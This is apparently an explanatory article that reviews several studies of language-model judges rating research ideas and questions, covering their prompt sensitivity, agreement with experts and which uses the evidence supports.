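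Testing only on human papers would have misleadingly suggested that GPT-5.4 was the steadier judge. On those pairs, Opus 4.6 lost about 21 points when the sentence was removed, while GPT-5.4 lost only 7. On the pairs with machine ideas, Opus 4.6 lost about 27 points and GPT-5.4 lost nearly 53.

Other changes to the prompt also affected judges differently. Deleting the warnings against trivial combinations made every judge worse on pairs with a machine idea, by 6 to 21 points. When the judges instead scored those ideas one at a time, the same deletion improved GPT-5.4 by 7 points and made Opus 4.5 worse by 8.

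The team then had the judges compare ideas from two generators, with no human ideas involved. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas beat Sonnet 4.5's in 38% of pairs under the full criteria and 67% under the "one novel, one not" prompt, so the measured advantage of Opus 4.5 depended heavily on the prompt. Ties don't count as wins, so Sonnet 4.5's ideas didn't necessarily win the remaining pairs. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 62–66% of pairs under all four prompts. The GPT judges still changed 13–25% of their individual verdicts when the prompt changed, but most of the changes cancelled out.

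### More reading and more reasoning

The team tried to improve the judges' accuracy by adding five abstracts of related papers to each idea. On the pairs with machine ideas, accuracy rose by 16 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5, while the other four judges stayed the same or did slightly worse.

To see why, the researchers read ten cases in which retrieval turned a correct verdict by GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. In one case, a human had proposed studying teams of AI agents in which one agent's mistake about an image spreads to the others. A reviewer had praised the new problem, and GPT-5.4 agreed at first. But it dismissed the idea as largely anticipated when given an earlier paper about such mistakes compounding within a single model.

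Retrieval can also make an old idea look new. Sonnet 4.5 proposed learning about taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure together. Without retrieved papers, GPT-5.4 called this "a broad composition of known components". Given five papers, none of which covered the whole combination, it called the idea novel. The prompt defined novelty relative to the papers supplied, which may lead a judge to treat five abstracts as the whole literature.

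A much more thorough search didn't solve the problem. The team let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, search the web without limit and gave it a very high reasoning budget. It cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and scored 0.11 lower, at 0.78 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. However, the test may understate the value of searching. The team excluded everything published after February 2025, almost seven months before the submission deadline, to stop judges from finding early versions of the papers they were judging. This cutoff could also have hidden work that made an idea less novel.

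Two specialised novelty checkers, including the one in Sakana AI's AI Scientist, did even worse. The cheapest ordinary prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost as little as 1/32 as much.

Lowering the reasoning effort reduced accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it. Rewriting abstracts as plans usually lowered accuracy a little, but it could also change how other choices affected a judge's accuracy. On pairs of human ideas, switching GPT-5.4 from the full criteria to "Which is novel?" lowered accuracy by 7 points with abstracts and 24 with plans. A developer who tests the prompt and the format separately therefore can't assume that the results will hold when the two are combined.

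### Opposite verdicts on research questions

Sternlicht and colleagues had one expert check a small part of their data. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared model judges directly with experts, using research questions instead of full ideas. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 papers. They built it in five steps:

1. **Choosing papers.** From about 200,000 computer science papers, they kept the most cited tenth of each subfield and then only those published at a conference or in a journal.
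2. **Finding influences.** Qwen3.5-27B looked at how each paper cites earlier work and picked out the works that had inspired it or competed with it.
3. **Extracting the contribution.** Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised the paper's ideas and contributions.
4. **Finding gaps.** Gemini 3 Flash listed the gaps in the earlier works that the paper had identified and addressed.
5. **Writing the questions.** Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the gaps and contributions into questions, about two per paper.

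Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked its own questions against the full papers and approved 98%. Human judges approved all 50 questions in a random sample, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both checks tested whether the paper addresses the question, but not whether the authors could have asked it before they knew the answer.

Six models each read the influential earlier works and wrote five new questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the questions for originality, for whether they addressed a gap, and for non-obviousness, meaning how much thought it takes to get from the earlier works to the question. Two experts then made blind comparisons on non-obviousness for 50 cases, each between the reference question and the best of GPT-5.5's five:

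| Judge | GPT-5.5's question wins | Reference question wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts preferred the reference questions, while the models preferred the machine ones, though the scoring rule exaggerates the models' preference. GPT-5.5 won a case if *any* of its five questions scored higher than the single reference question. A judge that ranked all six at random, without ties, would put a machine question first five times in six (83%), so Gemini's 82% could arise without any preference for machine questions. The experts' verdict is stronger evidence because they preferred the reference question even to the best of the five.

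The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases. They would have agreed in about half of cases by chance, given how often each expert chose each side. Both generally preferred the reference questions, but they agreed little about which cases were exceptions.

Experts often described the machine questions as narrow. If a background paper introduces a training method, for instance, asking when that method fails stays close to the paper, while asking how to make such training stable addresses a broader problem. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had the model judges score how closely each question was tied to its source, the judges favoured the reference question in 82% and 90% of cases. The models can therefore detect narrowness, but they don't seem to rate a question as less novel because of it unless a prompt mentions it.

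The authors report that these breadth scores matched the experts' choices on non-obviousness well, agreeing with Expert 1 in 72–76% of cases and Expert 2 in 46–50%. Always choosing the reference question would have matched the experts more often, in 78% of cases for Expert 1 and 56% for Expert 2. The scores therefore show that model judges can favor the reference questions overall, as the experts did, but not that they can predict the experts' choices on individual questions.

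In a second trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions with a prompt that left out some restrictive instructions. The experts found its questions broader but still preferred the reference in 62% and 56% of cases. As a judge, Gemini chose its own questions over the reference by 50% to 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split, at 40% to 38%.

### Did knowing the answer help the human questions?

The model that wrote the reference questions had access to what each paper contributed, while the models it competed with had only the earlier works. This difference could easily make the reference questions look less obvious.

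In the invented language project, the earlier works would describe ways to measure a model's confidence, and a model given those works might generate the question of how to measure confidence for obscure facts. Someone who had read the finished project could ask whether answers in several languages show when a model is guessing. The second question sounds more original because it contains the project's central idea.

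Some evidence points the other way. The reference questions were slightly closer to the earlier works than the machine questions were on a software measure of meaning, although such measures mostly capture topic. The model judges also read the same reference questions, and any extra insight in them did not lead the judges to prefer them.

Knowledge of the answer weakens the conclusion that people ask better questions than machines, but it can't explain why experts and models disagreed, since both judged the same text.

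### A judge that matched the experts

Other evidence favours model judges. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short insights and open problems for idea-generating agents. They used model judges to compare systems built on the database with nine others, and tested some of the judges against three experts.

The experts scored 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research areas, without knowing which system had produced them. They rated contribution, importance, two kinds of novelty, soundness and overall quality. The correlation between experts, averaged over these six measures, was 0.57. The correlation between GPT-6 Astra and the experts was 0.59, and it was lower for weaker models, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Soundness was the hardest measure to judge for both experts and models.

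With 72 ideas, a correlation near 0.6 on any one measure has a margin of error of about 0.15, so 0.59 and 0.57 are indistinguishable. The comparison also depends on a detail that the paper leaves open. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the experts' *average* score, it sets GPT-6 Astra against a less noisy standard than any one expert faced. A fourth expert as good as the other three would correlate with their average at about 0.67:

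√3 × 0.57 / √(1 + 2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.67

GPT-6 Astra would then be somewhat worse than an expert, though still useful.

The ideas also kept their original formats, so people and models may have agreed partly because both rated fuller proposals higher. Liu and colleagues found that expanding their own short ideas into detailed plans, without changing the core ideas, raised the model judges' scores for soundness and quality. It barely changed the scores for contribution and slightly lowered those for importance, so these two scores may depend more on the idea itself.

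GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas, so the sample contained no human ideas. The agreement test also left out Claude Opus 5.5, the other judge in the study's main results.

### Why both results can be true

Better models may explain part of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra is newer than any judge in the other two studies and agreement in *InsightPro* rose with model strength. But a stronger model isn't necessarily more consistent, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how the correlation changes with the prompt.

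The absence of human ideas probably matters more. Suppose experts would give three machine ideas 2, 4 and 6, and a model judge gives them 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect, although the judge overrates every idea by two points. If the judge correctly gives a human idea a 7, it will wrongly rank that idea below the best machine idea, which experts would give a 6. A test on machine ideas alone can't detect this bias toward machine ideas, but Sternlicht and colleagues and Sinhahajari and colleagues compared machine ideas with human ones.

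A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' will also disagree with them often. If the scores follow a bell curve, the judge will put a random pair of ideas in the same order as the experts about 70% of the time. It will do worse on close pairs, where a small change in the prompt can change which idea scores higher.

Models don't always agree well with experts, even when all the ideas come from AI. On TASTE, most models did about as well as guessing. Large differences between ideas are easier to agree on, and TASTE's proposals may have differed less than the ideas in *InsightPro* because they all came from one model rather than six systems.

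### Which uses the evidence supports

The easiest use of a language-model judge to defend is selecting ideas inside a generator, because the judge can often be wrong and still help. Suppose GPT-6 Astra picks the best of 100 ideas, its scores have a correlation of 0.59 with experts' scores, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Its top choice will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by its own scores and about 1.5 by the experts' (0.59 × 2.5). The gain is large, but the judge's score overstates it, so a different judge should assess the winner. Experts should also read a random sample of the rejected ideas, because the selected ideas won't reveal whether the judge consistently underrates one kind of good idea.

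Using a model to compare machine generators has some support, provided the result doesn't depend on a single prompt. Developers should choose several prompts and judge models from different companies in advance, and report the range of results. They should also have experts compare a sample of ideas from the same generators. With a hundred pairs, they could estimate a model's rate of agreement with the experts to within about ten percentage points. Having a second expert judge each pair would show how much agreement to expect.

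The ideas should also have the same length and format, since persuasive wording can earn a poor idea a higher rating than a good one. Later results, where they exist, provide another check. In *HINDSIGHT*, a model judge's ratings showed no significant difference in quality between two systems' ideas, although one system's ideas matched later papers much better than the other's.

The evidence doesn't support using a model alone to decide whether AI-generated research ideas are better than human ones. A developer would first have to show that the model agrees with experts who don't know the source of each idea. The test should use pairs of one human and one AI-generated idea, in the same field and with the same prompt. Experts should prefer the human idea in some pairs and the AI-generated idea in others, because otherwise the model could pass just by recognising the source.

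The evidence also doesn't support relying on a model to judge whether a particular idea is novel or sound. The models in SoundnessBench approved most of the unsound proposals under the standard prompt, and a single sentence can change a model's verdict on novelty. To judge novelty, an expert has to search for earlier work and read the closest papers. A model can suggest papers, and the expert can then check whether each one contains the idea.
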